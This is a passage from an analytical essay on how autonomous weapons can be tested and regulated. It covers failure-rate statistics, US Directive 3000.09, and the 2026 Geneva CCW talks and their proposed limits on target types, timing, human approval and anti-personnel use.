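A fair test would give soldiers, machines, and soldiers assisted by machines the same scenes, with the same information and the same time to decide. The scenes would include ambulances, people surrendering and enemies who try to deceive the sensors, in realistic proportions. Testers would count wrongful attacks and missed threats separately, because a machine that never fires makes no wrongful attacks. If soldiers made a wrongful attack in 1 per cent of scenes and the machine in 0.5 per cent, each would have to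 face about 4,700 scenes for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Because copies of the same machine can fail together, testers would also have to report results for the worst conditions they found, as well as the average.

Soldiers in a test know that nobody will die, so researchers would learn little from the results about the effect of fear, which is central to Arkin's argument. To study that effect, they would need records of every decision to fire or hold fire in real operations, including what information people had and whether software had contributed. They would also need someone other than the attacker to establish who the dead were. Researchers relying on the Pentagon's first account of the Kabul strike would have counted it as a correct identification.

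## Tests and limits: the US directive and the Geneva talks

Governments have written rules for autonomous weapons before reliable error rates were available. The US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and relies heavily on testing. In September 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed on a non-binding text about how people should control these weapons.

### What the Pentagon requires

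The latest published version of the directive dates from January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but developers must design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and its use, so a weapon may comply even if nobody approves its individual shots.

| Requirement | A misreading it could catch | A misreading it could miss |
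|---|---|---|
| Test in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts | A recogniser that fails when the camera looks straight down | A trick that nobody on the test range thought of |
| Minimise failures that could cause unintended engagements | An ambulance labelled as an armoured vehicle | Insurgents at a funeral, whom the recogniser labels correctly |
| Retest after changes to the system | A model that has forgotten ambulances since its last update | A change in the war, such as farmers driving a truck that only fighters used to drive |
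| Finish within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator | A drone still searching after the front line has moved | An ambulance that drives into the area |
| Give operators clear procedures for switching functions off | A series of wrong attacks, after the first one | A single wrong attack, or any attack by a drone without a radio link |

The marines who fooled DARPA's robot were free to adapt, so they gave its detector roughly the kind of test the directive calls for. But a real enemy has much more time and more reason to look for tricks.

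After a software change, engineers do regression testing, rerunning old tests to check that the safety features still work. They must also test any new behaviour the change introduces. This procedure suits a weapon that people update between missions, but not one that updates itself. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the American delegate listed when and how to review modified systems among the unresolved questions.

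An off switch works only if someone can contact the weapon, and nobody could contact the ten drones near Bakhmut after launch. The directive covers weapons but not separate software that recommends targets. No test of a missile would have caught the error at Minab, because the missiles went where people had sent them.

A service generally needs the approval of three senior officials, including the Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before it develops a new autonomous weapon and again before it fields one. The deputy secretary, the department's second-in-command, can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. The tests are still formally required after a waiver, but these officials no longer review whether they were good enough, even though in an emergency the weapon may soon face conditions that nobody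 has tested.

The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption would probably cover Patriot's automatic mode, and therefore the kind of weapon that shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

### A revision that is overdue

In June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg article. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by late November, so it is unclear whether the requirements in the table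 will remain.

Another document, a new Pentagon targeting doctrine, suggests which way the policy may go. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved the doctrine in April but has not published it. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a weaker safeguard than human approval, and adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This need not contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on such decisions but does not supply any.

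### Thirty thousand tests without a failure

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Suppose a commander would accept one wrongful attack for every 10,000 civilian vehicles that a weapon examines. Testers drive civilian vehicles past it, and it never fires. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, testers look for the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

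(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 clean trials, which would take 600 days at 50 a day. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total. If engineers then retrain the recogniser, the result no longer strictly applies.

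If 30,000 pictures come from 30 flights over the same test range, the pictures from each flight may look so alike that the weapon gets them all right or all wrong. The evidence is then closer to 30 independent trials than to 30,000, and would show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

The result also holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose they ran all 30,000 trials in clear weather, but in fog the weapon attacks one civilian vehicle in ten. If a twentieth of the civilian vehicles it meets in the war are in fog, it will wrongly attack at least one in 200, which is 50 times the rate the commander thought the tests had ruled out. Testers could sample fog, snow, smoke, dusk and other conditions separately, but each would need its own 30,000 trials to reach the same standard.

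Even with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a drone that examines 1,000 civilian vehicles per mission would wrongly attack at least one of them on about one mission in ten.

A computer can run millions of simulated trials, but a simulation without fog cannot show how a weapon will perform in fog. Test statistics are even less reliable against an enemy, because he does not choose conditions at random. Once he has found a paint pattern that makes the weapon mistake a school bus for a missile launcher, its average failure rate on ordinary buses hardly matters.

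Testing still finds common failures quickly. A recogniser that is right only a quarter of the time from overhead, as Simpson's was, has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten independent overhead images right in a row, so a few trials would expose it. Testing can't rule out rare failures, but armed forces can reduce the harm from them by restricting where, when and against what a weapon may act. Such restrictions were a large part of the argument in Geneva.

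### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. The group officially adopted its final text on 4 September, although delegates had stopped the clock and finished after midnight.

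The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. On the last evening, according to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that a weapon is autonomous if people give it a category of targets, such as tanks, and it works out which objects belong to the category. The definition apparently excludes a weapon that attacks only a specific group people have picked out, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon similarly calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or groups that an operator has selected.

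This distinction could leave a gap in the limits on autonomous weapons. Suppose an officer selects a column of ten vehicles at noon, and by the time a drone arrives at 12.40 an ambulance has joined the column to collect the wounded. This drone could misidentify the ambulance as easily as a drone searching for any armoured vehicle could, but the limits might not apply to it.

The text requires "control and human judgment" over the use of these weapons, to ensure that they comply with the law of armed conflict. Italy's delegate said people could exercise it "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". On that reading, a commander who studied an area carefully and then sent in drones without a radio link might comply. The rule would prohibit a commander from launching without asking who lived there,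 but it would not protect an ambulance that arrived after the launch.

The experts weakened the passage on predictability. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version mentions none of the four. The final text, as summarized by In den Bosch, requires that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances "can be understood". Earlier that week, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had explained a similar change by saying that an understanding is difficult to ensure.

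The new wording is less demanding. An engineer can understand how softmax turns raw scores into confidence and still be unable to predict that a particular ambulance will score 0.84. It is also unclear who must be able to understand the weapon. If it is enough that a specialist could understand it after a month of study, the commander who launches it may still not know what will trigger it.

The proposed limit on learning weapons was also dropped or weakened. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the previous December, would have barred a weapon from using machine learning to change its mission parameters in real time. If a target profile counts as a mission parameter, this could have stopped the drift that led a profile of military lorries to include tractors. After the adoption, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the elements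 still missing, along with legal reviews of modified systems and the technical details of testing. Türkiye's statement on the last evening refers to a paragraph about functions within human-authorised parameters, so a weaker limit may remain.

### Who wanted what

The United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to a treaty, and Washington sought flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for the late changes, which also removed references to ethics and to design and development. At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war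 better than other weapons. The American delegate was more positive about the text, and wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with subgroups for technical questions and voluntary exchanges between states about their practices.

Many more states wanted a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces this campaign to a statement that Brazil made for 42 countries in September 2025. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters, of which 70 belonged to the convention. Those 70 are 55 per cent of its members, but the convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot start negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, but still wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations. Its delegate said that another mandate for discussion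 alone would not settle the open questions.

Removing the word "predictability" from the text matters most in the case of states that wouldn't adopt strict rules on their own. In the next round of talks, they can cite an agreed text that omits it. States that want strict rules can still adopt them at home, and the removal doesn't itself make any weapon less predictable.

### Two more years

The convention's members met again from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their review conference. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and that about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

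The members compromised early on Saturday 21 November. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument, and will recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons the law of war prohibits and which it allows states to regulate.

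Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" that leaves a treaty possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". Their disappointment is understandable, since any single member can block a treaty in 2028, as it could in 2026. But the experts now have to produce an instrument rather than only the elements of one.

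### Narrower types of target

The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, so unlike a tank, they can lose that status before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians.

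This limit would rule out, as targets, the pick-up truck that farmers start to drive and many of the profiles that could drift to include tractors. It would not prevent a recogniser from mistaking an ambulance for a tank. It also would not protect Sharkey's hospital, because a military radar is still military by nature on a hospital's roof.

This restriction would be a serious military disadvantage because armies depend on ordinary vehicles. An autonomous drone could attack a tank but not the requisitioned lorry that brings its fuel. The main objection is that an enemy could exploit the rule by moving troops in vans. Those troops would still risk attack by piloted drones and artillery, so the advantage would be limited, but it would grow if autonomous weapons replaced those other weapons. Earlier drafts included the restriction, but it was gone by July.

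### Less time and a smaller area

Suppose a drone wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 1,000, and 200 pass through its area each hour. If it could attack repeatedly for ten hours, it would make two wrongful attacks on average. If its commander limited the search to half an hour, the average would fall to 0.1. But on the same road, the drone would also find only a twentieth as many enemy vehicles, so the number of wrongful attacks per enemy vehicle destroyed would not change.

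The benefit comes from choosing the right half-hour and the right stretch of road. A commander who knows that civilians have left a valley can send the drone there while his information is fresh, but ten hours later people may have returned. The December draft also mentioned limiting the number of engagements. This would cap the damage from one faulty weapon, but not the total damage from a thousand faulty weapons with one warhead each.

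Such limits hamper an army most when its targets are distant or mobile. A drone that takes 48 minutes to reach a road 80 km away can't work within a half-hour limit. Jamming can also make a drone stray out of its area. A ship under threat needs protection all day, so its crew would have to keep renewing the time limit, and might soon do so without thinking. The main objection is that even a small area, such as the single petrol station the operators at Zaporizhzhia picked out, can be full of people.

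### Approval with time to judge

A person who checks the target just before the attack can catch errors that earlier limits miss, such as the ambulance that joined the column. The person needs a clear picture, enough information about the target's surroundings, and enough time. If each decision takes 30 seconds, one operator can make 120 an hour, so a group of drones that flags 600 targets an hour needs five operators, which most armies can spare without much difficulty.

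Jammed links would prevent far more attacks. If jamming cut off 60 of every 100 drones before they reached their targets, and drones had to hold fire without approval, the army would lose 60 attacks. It could recover many of these with final-approach autonomy or fibre-optic cables, but neither works easily at 80 km. Against an incoming missile, there may be no time to get approval.

The main objection to this remedy is that approval can become a formality. An officer approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each, and a Patriot crew decided to fire on the Tornado. A rule that requires approval but sets no requirements for time or information would have allowed both. To justify the military disadvantage it creates, the rule would need a minimum standard for what the person sees and a way to check that he sometimes refuses.

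### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC also proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might also acquire these weapons.

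This would cover the insurgents with the coffin and the Bakhmut test. It would not have stopped a drone looking for propane tanks, and it would not protect a tank's crew, because the tank triggers the attack. Designers could still train a weapon to recognise people in order to call off an attack.

Under the ban, an army could no longer stop soldiers on foot by using weapons that work without a link. This can be a serious loss for a side with few soldiers, and may be why Ukrainian officials were discussing whether to relax their country's own restrictions. The strongest argument against the ban is that the alternative may be worse. If a trench certainly contains no civilians, a drone that attacks only people it detects might do less damage to the surroundings than an hour of shelling. But a soldier who raises his hands in that trench depends on the drone to recognise his surrender, and nobody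 has published a test showing that a drone can do this reliably. Artillery shells cannot recognise surrender, but the crew firing them can stop when someone reports a white flag.

A ban would be hard to verify, because a software change could switch the same drone from searching for tanks to searching for people within a day. Inspectors would need to examine the code or the training data. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, stated for the record in September that nothing in the Geneva text should require states to share either.
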